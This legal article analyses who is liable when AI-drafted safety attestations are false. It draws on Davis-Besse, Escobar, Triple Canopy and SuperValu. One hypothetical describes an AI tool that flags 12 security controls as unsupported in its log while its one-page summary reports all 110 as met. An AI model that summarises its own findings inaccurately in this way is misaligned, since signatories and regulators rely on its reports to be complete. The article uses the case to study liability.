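# Liability for AI-Generated Attestations in Safety Cases and Compliance Certifications

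## Who signs, who drafts and who relies on a safety attestation

An attestation is a statement that a product, a company or a system meets a stated requirement, made by someone who is accountable for it. Carmakers attest that their cars comply with federal safety standards. Nuclear operators attest that a reactor can keep running until its next shutdown. Attestations let other people act without checking for themselves. A regulator cannot keep engineers at every plant all year, and a parent cannot take a toy to a laboratory, so both rely on the statement of someone who has checked, or should have checked.

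AI now drafts some safety attestations and produces some of the evidence behind them. This makes it harder to decide who is liable when an attestation is false, because much of the law depends on what some person knew, and a company can now file a long technical document that nobody there has read closely. Liability could fall on the signatory (the person or company in whose name the attestation is issued), the tool maker (the company that supplied the AI) or any outside certifier (an independent auditor or test house that vouched for the result).

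### Self-certification, outside certification and safety cases

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual steps. Someone examines the product and produces evidence, such as a test or inspection report. Someone then decides whether the evidence shows that the product meets the requirement. Attestation comes only after that decision, so a laboratory that has reported a measurement has not yet attested to anything.

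In self-certification, the product's maker issues the statement. Another NIST document describes how US carmakers do this with a permanent label on each vehicle. Carnahan and Phelps consider the method suitable where a defect would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where bad products can be removed from the market. Because a defect in a car can kill, the US scheme has to rely on penalties and recalls.

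In outside certification, an independent body makes the statement. The Federal Communications Commission requires this for devices built to transmit radio signals. Private bodies approved by the commission issue the certificates and later take samples from suppliers or shops to check that the devices still comply. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises private laboratories to certify workplace products, and audits them. Outside certification gives extra confidence because the certifier is independent, although the manufacturer usually pays the certifier.

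An attestation of either kind creates no liability by itself. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, carries a note that the assurance does not "of itself, afford contractual or other legal guarantees". Anyone who wants redress for a false one has to find a statute, a regulation or a tort that covers it. (The same dictionary, Electropedia, discourages the word "self-certification", since readers may take it for the outside kind. American law uses "certify" for both.)

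When a system is too complicated for a fixed list of tests, a regulator may want a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Its claim is a statement that is either true or false, its evidence is material such as test results, and its argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A safety case becomes an attestation when somebody signs it.

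A real argument of this kind appears in *United States v. Geisen*, a ruling of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit that staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC (2010), attached to a motion. In autumn 2001 the operator of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie, wanted to postpone a reactor inspection until a refuelling shutdown the following April, and claimed that the reactor could safely run until then. Its evidence was video from earlier inspections, which it said showed no leaks in 1996. The company argued that no crack could therefore be older than May 1996 and that, in the worst case, a crack would take seven and a half years to grow beyond a safe size, which would not happen before late 2003. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the 1996 inspection, and the engineer who ran that inspection had estimated at the time that he could see fifty or sixty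 per cent of the area.

### One attestation, from the camera to the regulator

The inspection concerned the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which has 69 nozzles for the control rods. Coolant leaking through a cracked nozzle leaves boric acid on the lid, and the acid corrodes carbon steel. After cracks turned up at a similar plant in South Carolina, the NRC told operators in August 2001 to inspect every nozzle by the end of the year or justify waiting. Federal rules required the answer in writing, under oath or affirmation.

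The raw evidence was videotape, which technicians had recorded at each refuelling by pushing a camera through small holes around the base of the lid. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who had led the cleaning in 2000, reviewed the tapes and wrote the first draft of the company's answer. He wrote that 95 per cent of the nozzles had been inspected that year. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who had run the 1996 inspection, doubted the figure. Siemaszko changed it to "majority", and then to 90 per cent after Rodney Cook, the contractor assembling the answer, asked what "majority" meant. In a later letter, the company told the NRC that it had viewed 45 of the 69 nozzles in 2000. At trial, the government's expert counted 23 nozzles visible on the tapes, only five of them well enough to meet the NRC's standard.

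Each letter travelled with a "green sheet", an internal cover page for the employees who had written or reviewed it. David Geisen, the manager of design engineering, signed the first green sheet for himself and for his boss. Goyal signed too, though he testified that he was uncomfortable doing so.

NRC staff were hard to persuade. In November Geisen played them excerpts from the tapes. One staff member testified that the excerpts left out stretches with large deposits, but Geisen testified that he had shown the whole 1996 tape. The NRC eventually let the plant run until 16 February 2002 and wrote that the company had "provided sufficient information to justify operation". During the shutdown that followed, workers found a football-sized cavity in the lid. The acid had gone through the carbon steel and left only a stainless steel lining, at most 0.38 inches thick.

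Several parties were held responsible for those letters. The operating company, which was the signatory, agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). A jury convicted Geisen on three counts and acquitted Cook. Goyal and three others signed deferred prosecution agreements. Writing the draft did not protect Siemaszko from liability, and a separate jury convicted him, according to the Justice Department's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008).

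At Davis-Besse, no outside certifier vouched for the inspections, and no one supplied software that wrote any part of the letters. A nuclear operator today could well have such a software supplier.

### Where AI can enter

AI could take over any of the jobs in that story: collecting the evidence, judging it (watching the tapes and counting nozzles), drafting the letter, reviewing the draft, and reading the letter for the regulator. Nuclear licensing already has trials or plans for using AI in most of these jobs.

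*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drafting test at Idaho National Laboratory. A pre-release Microsoft tool running OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. Nuclear safety analysts who read the chapter estimated that the tool would save about half the writing time, but they also found errors. The chapter included boric acid controls and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other types of reactor, and gave a thermal power of 600 megawatts for a test site that takes reactors of up to 20 megawatts. It also contained stray instructions and fragments of conversation between AI agents.

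GPT-4o was an old model by then, and Sinha Roy and colleagues got better sections from newer ones. The stray instructions are also a minor concern, since any reader would spot them. The claim about boric acid is more troubling because it is true of many reactors but not of this one, so a reviewer has to know the design to catch the error. The people running the tool were not nuclear safety specialists.

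The same study shows that errors can enter as early as the selection of source material. The tool retrieved passages from the project's documents, and its operators could set how closely a passage had to match before the tool used it. At a low setting, the draft included many features that nuclear plants often have, such as secondary control centres, but that had no clear basis in this plant's documents. Whoever signs such a chapter is also vouching for that setting, which they may never have seen.

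A month later the Department of Energy (2026) announced that software from Everstar had turned a safety analysis into 208 pages of licence-application material in one day, work that takes a team four to six weeks. The software also flagged missing information, which is a form of judging the evidence. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that an expert checked the output and found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The department is promoting this technology, and its announcement gives no count of errors. The department's next step is an AI agent that will review AI-written documents against NRC guidance before anyone submits them.

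Slides from the NRC list reviews of licence renewals and power increases among its uses for generative AI. The NRC is under strong pressure to speed up its reviews. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, a presentation from Argonne National Laboratory, Dave (2026) contrasted the seven years and $500 million that one reactor developer spent with the 18 months that an executive order now allows. Dave also reported that 95 per cent of exchanges between the NRC and advanced-reactor applicants involved no blocking issue. That figure could be taken as a measure of waste, but a regulator arguably has to read those exchanges to find the ones that do involve a blocking issue, and Davis-Besse was a case of that kind. A critical report by Guerra and Khlaaf for the AI Now Institute examines how several "fast-tracking" initiatives, including generative AI in licensing, affect nuclear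 safety. If software drafts the document, checks it and then reads it for the regulator, it is quite possible that no human will look at the tapes.

### Why the AI is not a defendant

Federal criminal statutes apply to "whoever" commits the prohibited act. The GPO's text of the general definitions for Acts of Congress extends "whoever" to corporations, partnerships and similar bodies as well as individuals, but does not list software. The list may not be exhaustive, because the definition uses the word "include", but a program has no assets to pay a fine and cannot serve a sentence.

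Four states, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, have gone further and banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) argues that such laws are premature, mainly because research on AI consciousness is unsettled. Even if that is right, AI systems have no legal personhood now.

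California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, bars defendants in civil suits who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. For example, a signatory can argue that nobody could have foreseen the tool's error, and a tool maker can argue that the signatory's staff rewrote the draft. A court then has to divide responsibility among the people and companies involved.

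### The legal routes

| Route | What it covers | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | False claims for federal money | Actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard |
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 (a crime) | Materially false statements in federal matters | "Knowingly and willfully" |
| Penalties under sector rules, such as the NRC's 10 C.F.R. 50.9 | Incomplete or inaccurate information given to the regulator | None in the text of the NRC rule |
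| Negligent misrepresentation | False information on which someone relied and lost money | Lack of reasonable care |
| Consumer-deception law | Claims likely to mislead consumers | Usually none |

Deliberate ignorance means avoiding a fact one suspects to be true, and reckless disregard means making a statement while aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false. Private people can also sue under the False Claims Act on the government's behalf, for a share of any money recovered.

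AI drafting matters least where liability does not depend on what anyone knew. The NRC rule requires information to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", so an operator that files an inaccurate chapter breaches it whether a person or a program wrote the chapter. Tort law requires a little more than inaccuracy. The California Senate analysis of the state's AI bill cites existing liability for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, and the Assembly analysis cites existing liability for wilful deceit. Negligent misrepresentation falls between the two, since the speaker need not have lied but must have lacked reasonable grounds for believing the statement.

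Section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code requires the most proof. It carries up to five years in prison, and more in terrorism cases. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual*, prosecutors charging a false statement must prove that the defendant made the statement or used the document, that it was false and material, that the defendant acted knowingly and willfully, and that the matter fell within a federal agency's jurisdiction. Concealment is a separate charge that requires a legal duty to disclose.

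A statement is material if it was capable of influencing the agency's decision, even if the agency did not believe or read it. A defendant therefore cannot defeat materiality by showing that the regulator's software only skimmed the document. The statement also need not go directly to the agency. The Justice Department cites a case about falsified test reports sent to a private firm building a nuclear plant, and by that reasoning an outside test house could also be liable.

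The defendant's state of mind is harder to prove. The Justice Department maintains that defendants must have known, in a general sense, that their conduct was unlawful. Some appeals courts require only that the speaker deliberately made a statement he knew was false, while three, including the Sixth Circuit, also require an intent to deceive. Deliberate ignorance can substitute for knowledge. In Geisen's case, the judge told jurors that they could convict on that theory only if Geisen "was aware of a high probability" that the submissions were false or concealed material facts, and that carelessness, negligence or foolishness was not enough.

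By that standard, an engineer who skims an AI-written chapter and signs it is careless but has not committed a crime under section 1001. An engineer who saw the same tool write boric acid controls into a chapter on a gas-cooled reactor last month, and who now decides not to check its work, is at much greater legal risk. Prosecutors would still have to show what the engineer had seen. Against Geisen, they had emails from a worried colleague and an investigator's notes of Geisen's admission that he had watched the tapes, and the trial judge still called it a close case. If software had processed the tapes and written the captions, there might have been no worried colleague whose emails could serve as evidence.

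## Universal Health Services v. Escobar: when a certification is false and material

The False Claims Act requires less proof of a guilty mind than section 1001, but the falsehood must be tied to a claim for federal money and matter to the official who pays. Courts now start from the Supreme Court's decision in *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) when deciding what counts as false and what matters enough.

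### Accurate billing codes, unqualified staff

Yarushka Rivera, a teenager on Medicaid in Massachusetts, received counselling for five years at Arbour Counseling Services, a clinic owned by a subsidiary of Universal Health Services. In May 2009 she reacted badly to a drug that a supposed doctor there had prescribed. She died of a seizure that October, aged 17.

A counsellor at the clinic then told Yarushka's mother and stepfather, Carmen Correa and Julio Escobar, that few of the staff had licences. Only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed. The woman who diagnosed her with bipolar disorder had a doctorate from an unaccredited internet college, and the state had rejected her application to be a psychologist. The practitioner presented as a psychiatrist was a nurse who could not lawfully prescribe without supervision. About 23 unlicensed employees were seeing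 patients unsupervised. These facts come from the parents' complaint, which the courts had to take as true at that stage.

The clinic billed Medicaid with payment codes for services such as individual or family therapy, and with identification numbers that corresponded to job titles such as clinical social worker. The codes described the kind of service Yarushka had received, but the bills did not disclose that the staff who provided it lacked the qualifications and supervision that state rules required. Some staff had misstated their credentials to get their identification numbers.

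The parents sued as relators, the Act's term for private people who sue on the government's behalf. The trial court dismissed the case because, with one exception, the rules the clinic had broken were not conditions of payment. The First Circuit revived it, reasoning that every bill implies compliance with the conditions of payment. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches and sent the case back.

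### When an omission makes a claim false

A plaintiff under the Act must prove falsity, causation, knowledge and materiality (Judge Hardiman, *U.S. ex rel. Petratos v. Genentech*, Third Circuit, 2017). Falsity is often simple. *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026) gives the example of a contractor that bills for gunpowder and delivers sawdust. A certificate that reports a test nobody ran is just as plainly false, whether a person or a program invented the result.

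Implied false certification covers documents that are accurate as far as they go. The Supreme Court held that a claim can be false on this theory "at least" where two conditions hold:

- The claim does more than ask for payment: it makes specific representations about the goods or services.
- The defendant's silence about breaking a material requirement turns those representations into misleading half-truths.

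The Court took the idea of a half-truth from the common law. A seller of land who mentions two planned roads nearby, but not a third that might cut through the property, misleads the buyer. A job applicant misleads an employer if his CV lists his past jobs and then "retirement", when he spent the retirement in prison for a $12 million bank fraud. In the same way, anyone told that a social worker at a Massachusetts clinic had counselled a teenager would assume the social worker was qualified.

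The Court left open whether a bare invoice can be a half-truth, and lower courts have since disagreed. According to Benedetto and colleagues, the Ninth Circuit requires both conditions, while the Fourth Circuit has upheld a claim based on invoices that listed only the number of guards and their hours. A contractor that sends one-line bills therefore has a better defence in some parts of the country than in others.

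Safety attestations rarely raise that difficulty because they consist largely of specific representations. The Act also covers anyone who knowingly makes or uses a false record material to a false claim, so a false attestation can create liability even if the invoice sent with it is almost blank.

### What makes a falsehood material

As under section 1001, a false statement is material if it could influence the decision, here the decision to pay. Read alone, that test could cover almost any breach. But the Court called the standard "demanding" and focused on how the recipient would probably behave, or did behave, on learning the truth. It listed several kinds of evidence, none of them decisive.

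When a contract or regulation expressly labels compliance a condition of payment, the label is relevant to materiality but does not settle it. At oral argument, the government accepted that, on its view, a health contractor that broke a requirement to buy American-made staplers would violate the Act by billing without disclosing the breach. The Court rejected that view because the Act is not meant to punish insignificant breaches. A requirement can also be material without the label. If an agency orders guns, for example, the requirement that they shoot is material even if the contract does not state it. Universal Health asked the Court to limit liability to labelled conditions, but the Court objected that the government might then label every rule a condition of payment.

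The government's response to similar breaches is usually better evidence of materiality than whether it labelled the requirement a condition of payment. A requirement is more likely to be material if the defendant knows that the government consistently refuses to pay when it is broken. If the government pays a particular claim in full despite actually knowing of the breach, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material. It is also strong evidence against materiality if the government regularly pays that type of claim despite actually knowing of the breach and has not signalled a change in position. A right to refuse payment proves little by itself, since agencies have many rights they never use.

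Courts also consider whether the breach goes to "the very essence of the bargain". The phrase appears only in a footnote of *Escobar*, in a quotation from an older contract case, but Benedetto and colleagues describe it as the most influential factor today. They contrast a doctor without a medical licence with a medical practice that forgot to renew its corporate certificate, a lapse the Fourth Circuit found immaterial. In another case they discuss, a military contractor had allegedly inflated its headcount data, but the data did not affect what it billed, so the falsehood was immaterial even if deliberate.

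Minor or insubstantial breaches are not material, however the government labels them. This factor overlaps with whether a breach goes to the essence of the bargain, and courts may do better to treat all these factors as evidence on one question, which Benedetto and colleagues phrase as whether the government would have cared.

It is hard to predict whether a court will find a breach material. Mann, in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud*, thought Universal Health had a strong chance of winning when the case went back, because Massachusetts had investigated and settled for a nominal fine and better training. The First Circuit instead found the breaches material and compared them to selling the government guns that could not fire. One answer to Mann is that Medicaid had paid the bills before it knew about the staffing breaches, and a mild penalty afterwards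 is weaker evidence that they were immaterial than a knowing payment would have been.

### Guards who could not shoot, and a cancer drug

*Triple Canopy*, a Fourth Circuit case, shows how strong the evidence of materiality can be. The company had a one-year contract to guard Al Asad Airbase in Iraq. According to the National Law Review, its guards had to hit a target at 25 metres with at least 23 of 40 rounds. The company brought in about 332 guards from Uganda. Omar Badr, the relator, alleged that they could not pass this test and that the company falsified their scorecards. The company's one-line monthly invoices did not mention marksmanship.

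In *United States ex rel. Badr v. Triple Canopy, Inc*, Judge Shedd (2017) held that the government had stated a valid case. He reasoned that common sense suggests an agency paying for armed security in a war zone would want guards who can "shoot straight". He also relied on the cover-up because, as the court had said in an earlier ruling quoted by Courthouse News, a company that thought the requirement immaterial would hardly have organised repeated falsification of records. Shedd also noted that the government had not renewed the contract and had joined the lawsuit immediately.

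The government's decision to join the lawsuit is the weakest of these points, because if suing counts as evidence that a breach was material, the government can create that evidence in any case it wants to win. Non-renewal is better evidence because the government has to give something up. It is sound to infer materiality from concealment here, though companies also hide things out of embarrassment.

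*Petratos* involved a more serious alleged harm than the previous case, but the claim was weaker. Gerasimos Petratos was head of healthcare data analytics at Genentech, which makes the cancer drug Avastin. Medicare paid $1.13 billion a year for the drug. Petratos alleged that the company, under a programme called "Optimizing Data Value", avoided analyses that might reveal side effects, and told him to stop when he objected. Without the missing data, doctors certified that the drug was "reasonable and necessary" for patients who, in one oncologist's opinion, should have had a lower dose or none.

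The Third Circuit accepted that such claims could be false even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug, because the individual doctor's judgement also helps determine whether a treatment is reasonable and necessary. It still dismissed the case. Petratos did not dispute that Medicare would have paid with full knowledge of the reporting failures, and he acknowledged that the FDA would not have acted differently. He had given his evidence to the FDA and the Justice Department in 2010 and 2011. Over the next six years, the FDA approved three more uses for Avastin and the Justice Department took no action.

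Petratos argued that the alleged falsehood was material because doctors would otherwise have prescribed less of the drug, and Medicare would have paid less. Hardiman answered that this was an argument about causation, and that materiality concerns the government's decision to pay. His answer follows from the Act's purpose of protecting the treasury, but it has the uncomfortable result that a falsehood can change what happens to patients and still be immaterial. Hardiman conceded that the allegations might be true and the concerns well founded, but left any reform to the other branches.

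### False statements to a regulator that does not pay

Many attestations go to a regulator, while another agency pays for the product. For example, the FDA approves a medical product and Medicare pays for it. A plaintiff then has to show that the false statement led to the approval and that the approval led to the payment.

The claim in *D'Agostino v. ev3* failed because it did not establish that false statements caused the FDA to approve Onyx, a device for blocking abnormal blood vessels in the brain, in July 2005. *D'Agostino v. EV3, Inc., et al* (2016) recounts that D'Agostino was a sales representative at ev3 until 2010. He alleged that the FDA would have refused approval had it known about safety problems and that the company did not intend to train doctors adequately or keep its marketing to the approved use. According to FDA Law Blog's *First Circuit Rejects Fraud-on-FDA Allegations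 Under False Claims Act*, he claimed only that the false statements "could have" influenced the agency. The First Circuit held that this did not establish causation, since Medicare would still have paid if the FDA would have approved Onyx without those statements.

The FDA had also left the approval in place after hearing the allegations. Without official agency action, the court saw no way to establish that the FDA would have refused approval, a problem it called a "fatal gap" (quoted in Bexis 2016). FDA Law Blog's *The Other Shoe Drops on ev3* reports that Medicare's continued payments also undermined materiality. The First Circuit extended this reasoning to artificial joints the next year. FDA Law Blog's *How Much Detail Do You Want* (2017) reports that the court rejected claims about false statements to the FDA because the agency had learned of problems with the devices and had not withdrawn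 its clearance.

In *United States ex rel. Campie v. Gilead Sciences* (2017), decided seven months after *D'Agostino*, the Ninth Circuit allowed a False Claims Act suit based on fraud on the FDA to proceed. Bexis had concluded that this basis for suing was "effectively dead." Gilead had told the FDA that the active ingredient in three HIV drugs would come from registered plants in Canada, Germany, the United States and South Korea. The relators alleged that for 16 months from December 2007, the company used an ingredient from an unregistered plant in China and attributed it to its approved South Korean supplier.

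Gilead replied that the government had kept paying after it learned the truth. But according to Severson & Werson, the relators alleged that Gilead had also won the continued approval dishonestly, by altering test results for the ingredient. Constantine Cannon's *Ninth Circuit Finds Materiality in the Face of Continued Government Payment* quotes the court as saying it would be a mistake "to read too much into the FDA's continued approval." FDA Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Revives False Claims Act Case Applying Escobar Materiality Standard* reports that the court treated the significance of the FDA's inaction as a matter for proof rather than a ground for dismissal, the opposite of the First Circuit's approach.

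The Ninth Circuit has the better argument about what an agency's inaction proves. An agency may leave a drug on the market because patients depend on it, or because it lacks the staff to investigate. But the First Circuit has good reason for caution, because a jury would otherwise have to guess what FDA experts would have done. In either court, a regulator's failure to act after learning the whole truth from an honest source is close to the best evidence a defendant could have.

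The government can also end a case that a court might have let proceed. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and lost her job on the day she contacted the FDA. She alleged that Pfizer had sent the agency fabricated or manipulated trial data, and that the government relied on the resulting authorisation when it bought the vaccine. The Justice Department first declined to take part, then intervened to have the suit dismissed, arguing among other things that it lacked merit and conflicted with public-health policy. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in November 2026 in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. United States*, in an opinion by Judge Willett (2026). The ruling rests on the government's control over claims brought in its name, so it does not change the law of materiality.

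### Is the use of AI material, or only the error?

*Escobar* predates AI-drafted filings, but its test can be applied to them. Suppose an engineering firm with a federal contract uses an AI tool to draft a reactor safety analysis for the Department of Energy and does not disclose the tool. The omission alone would probably be immaterial under most contracts, because the department is paying for an accurate analysis and has itself promoted software that produces licensing documents in a day. If the analysis is correct, the undisclosed tool resembles the foreign staplers in the Court's example. But an analysis that describes a cooling system the reactor does not have could well change the department's decision, and the error would be just as material if an engineer had made it.

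The best counterargument comes from *Escobar* itself. Yarushka's parents did not have to prove that any particular therapy session went badly, because the breach concerned who did the work. So if a contract requires a licensed engineer to examine the analysis and software examines it instead, the engineer's absence may well be material even if every number is right. Billing that work as forty hours of "senior engineering review" would be at least a half-truth. Failing to record which version of the tool the firm used is closer to the lapsed corporate certificate, and so less likely to be material.

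An agency that asks whether a firm used AI, and receives a false "no", has a stronger case, because the question suggests that it cares about the answer. It would still need evidence that the answer affected payment, since a box on a form is only a label. Evidence that the firm stripped traces of the tool from its files would help, as the falsified scorecards did in *Triple Canopy*. The inference would be weaker, however, because a firm might hide its use of AI simply to protect its hourly rates or its reputation. (Protecting hourly rates could be a fraud of its own, if the firm bills for hours that nobody worked.)

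### Does routine acceptance excuse the errors?

If a regulator routinely accepts AI-drafted filings, it is hard to argue later that AI drafting is material, but errors in those filings can still be material. *Escobar* gives weight to payment despite "actual knowledge that certain requirements were violated", and an official can know that software wrote a chapter without knowing that the chapter is wrong. Knowing that such tools make mistakes is not enough either, because those mistakes may be corrected before filing. The expert who compared Everstar's output to a first draft was describing a document that someone still had to correct.

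Materiality becomes harder to prove if officials keep finding the same kind of error and keep paying. If reviewers see nonexistent cooling systems in one analysis after another but approve every invoice without asking questions, a contractor could use that record as strong evidence that the government did not consider the errors material. An agency under pressure to work faster could build up such a record unintentionally. *Escobar* suggests that past payments count for less once the government has signalled a change in position. It would therefore help for the agency to give notice that it will refuse payment for analyses with such errors, provided that it then does refuse.

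The outcome is less clear if the agency's own software flagged an error but no official read the flag. The defendant would have to argue that an unread flag counts as actual knowledge. That argument seems weak for a single filing, but it would be harder to dismiss if a log recorded a thousand flags, each followed by a payment.

### What a false claim costs

The Act triples the government's loss and adds a penalty for each false claim. The Supreme Court in 2016 gave that penalty as up to $10,000, subject to adjustment for inflation. For a contractor that caused a loss of $1 million through 12 false invoices, the maximum at the 2016 figure is:

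| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Treble damages | 3 × $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Penalties | 12 × $10,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | | $3,120,000 |

Inflation makes little difference here, since even a penalty of $30,000 per invoice would bring the total only to $3.36 million. The number of claims can matter much more. If a clinic caused the same $1 million loss through 5,000 small bills, the penalties alone could reach $50 million at the 2016 figure.

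Both sides would therefore fight over the size of the loss, which the False Claims Act triples. In *Triple Canopy*, the government complained that it had paid full price for every unqualified guard. If a safety analysis had one bad chapter, the contractor would argue that the loss is the cost of correcting that chapter, and the government might argue that an unreliable analysis is worth nothing.

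### Claims for money, and who can bring them

The False Claims Act applies only when someone claims federal money or avoids a debt to the government. The Davis-Besse letters, though false, asked the NRC for time, not money, so they were not claims for payment under the Act. Likewise, a company that sells its AI system only to private customers does not make a claim for payment by telling a regulator the system is safe. For such statements, *Escobar* is only an analogy for considering whether the truth would have changed the regulator's decision. If the same company sells the system to a federal agency under a contract with safety requirements, the Act applies directly.

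Avoiding a debt to the government is called a reverse false claim. Relator Jack Palmer tried this theory against Tata Consultancy Services, alleging that the company owed the government higher visa fees for its foreign workers. The Fifth Circuit rejected it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tata Consultancy Prevails in Whistleblower’s Fraud Appeal* (2026). Saving money through a false safety filing is very different from avoiding a debt to the government.

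Private enforcement under the Act also faces a constitutional challenge. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a Medicare fraud suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, ruling that relators act as officers of the United States whom the president has not appointed. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 1 September 2026 in *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), holding that a relator is not an officer because the role is not a continuing position. It reasoned that the role lasts for one case, pays at most a single share of the proceeds, and does not pass to a successor. That share can reach 30 per cent, or $936,000 in the example of the 12 invoices.

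The court sent back two other arguments: that relators take executive power that the Constitution gives only to the president, and that the president cannot supervise them closely enough. It did not decide whether relators exercise significant government authority. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that every appeals court to rule on such challenges has rejected them, but that three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the issue. Crowell & Moring's *Next Stop, Supreme Court* (2026) calls a request for Supreme Court review likely. If the challengers win, only the government could bring these cases. Badr, Petratos, D'Agostino and Jackson all worked in the businesses they accused, and an engineer who watches colleagues file AI drafts unread would be a natural relator too.

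## SuperValu and Science Applications: whose knowledge counts when software wrote the statement

A relator who shows that an attestation was false and material must still show that the company made it "knowingly", a requirement lawyers call scienter. Any of three states of mind is enough under the False Claims Act: actual knowledge that the claim is false, deliberate ignorance, or reckless disregard. The Act does not require proof of a specific intent to defraud.

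All three definitions assume that someone had thoughts about the statement, but when software drafts it, perhaps no one did. Suppose a federal contractor must attest that it has 110 security controls in place before an agency will pay its invoices. An AI tool gathers the evidence and drafts the attestation. It finds no evidence for 12 of the controls and marks them as unsupported in its log, but the one-page summary lists all 110 as met. A company officer signs the attestation. An investigator later finds that seven of the 12 controls never existed, and the agency would not have paid had it known.

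The seven missing controls make the attestation false. The tool's flags alone would not make it false, because a control can be in place even if the tool could not find the paperwork. If all 12 flagged controls had been in place, the statement that the company met 110 controls would have been true, and nobody's state of mind would have mattered.

### SuperValu: what the defendant believed

The leading case on scienter is the Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). Medicaid and Medicare often pay a pharmacy no more than its "usual and customary" price for a drug. In 2006 Walmart began selling 30-day supplies of many drugs for $4, and two rival chains, SuperValu and Safeway, responded with discounts. According to the relators, both kept reporting their higher retail prices for reimbursement. Between 2008 and 2012, Safeway charged $10 in 94 per cent of its cash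 sales of a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug, while reporting prices as high as $108.

The relators also had evidence of what executives thought. A middleman that handled drug claims had notified both chains in 2006 that "usual and customary" referred to the discounted price. In emails, SuperValu executives called their programme a "stealthy approach", and Safeway warned employees in a document not to mention price-matching when writing to stores.

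None of this mattered to the Seventh Circuit, which first asked whether the chains' conduct fit any objectively reasonable reading of the rule that no authority had ruled out. It held that because someone could reasonably have read "usual and customary" as the retail price, the chains had not acted knowingly, even if they had read it correctly and thought their claims were false. *Reasonable, but Wrong*, a Columbia Law Review piece on earlier Eighth Circuit decisions, had warned that letting defendants exploit any ambiguity would in effect remove actual knowledge and deliberate ignorance from the Act.

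A unanimous Supreme Court rejected the defence. Justice Thomas wrote that scienter depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, not on what a reasonable person might have believed or on a reading that the defendant's lawyers came up with later. He imagined a driver who passes a sign saying "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The sign is vague, but if a police officer told the driver that morning that anything over 50 mph was unreasonable, the driver can hardly defend doing 80 by saying that someone else might have read the sign differently.

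The chains also argued that they had at most misstated the law, which traditionally is not fraud. Thomas compared them to a plumber who falsely tells a homeowner that his work complies with state law, which is a claim about the pipes as well as the building code. Most safety attestations likewise make factual claims as well as legal ones, so an officer who understood "met" to mean "in place" could not later avoid liability by arguing that it might have meant "planned".

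But the officer in the 110-control example understands the words and does not know the facts, unlike the pharmacies, which knew their own prices and disputed what the words meant. Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard therefore matter more for the officer than the holding on ambiguity. As the Court defined them, both begin with awareness of a substantial risk that the statement is false.

In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether the Act also covers a wider, objective kind of recklessness, because the relators in *SuperValu* did not need it. In some civil cases, courts call a defendant reckless for running a risk so obvious that he should have known of it, even if he did not. SCOTUSblog observed at the time that the justices had avoided the "more nuanced questions", and whether the Act covers objective recklessness may be the most important of them for AI-drafted attestations.

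### Must the signatory know that the falsehood matters?

Knowing that a statement is false is different from knowing that the government would care. The Fifth Circuit's *United States ex rel. Montcrief v. Peripheral Vascular Associates* (2025) concerned a surgical practice in San Antonio that billed Medicare for vascular ultrasounds. Its billing code covered both the scan and a doctor's interpretation, but the practice sometimes sent the bill before any doctor had interpreted the scan. A jury counted 2,755 such claims for patients who had a scan without seeing a doctor.

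An old email showed that the practice understood it could not bill for a study until someone had interpreted it. Around early 2017 it began waiting for the doctors' reports, partly to avoid audit requests, but the trial court found that it went back to its old method when it realised that about a third of its revenue would arrive more slowly. The Fifth Circuit held that this showed at least reckless disregard or deliberate ignorance, without the need for a jury. In a second group of claims, doctors had recorded their interpretations in the patient's main file but had not yet written a separate report. The court held that a jury would have to decide what the practice had known about these claims, because the billing manual was unclear about whether an interpretation in the main file was enough and the email did not address it.

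The practice also wanted the jury to decide whether it had known that the falsehoods were material. The Fifth Circuit held that this was unnecessary where a defendant states an outright falsehood, as the practice's doctors did when they certified that services had been furnished. It read *Escobar*'s language about knowing that a requirement is material as concerning misleading omissions. The D.C. Circuit had required proof of both kinds of knowledge in 2010, but that case also involved an omission, so the two courts do not directly conflict.

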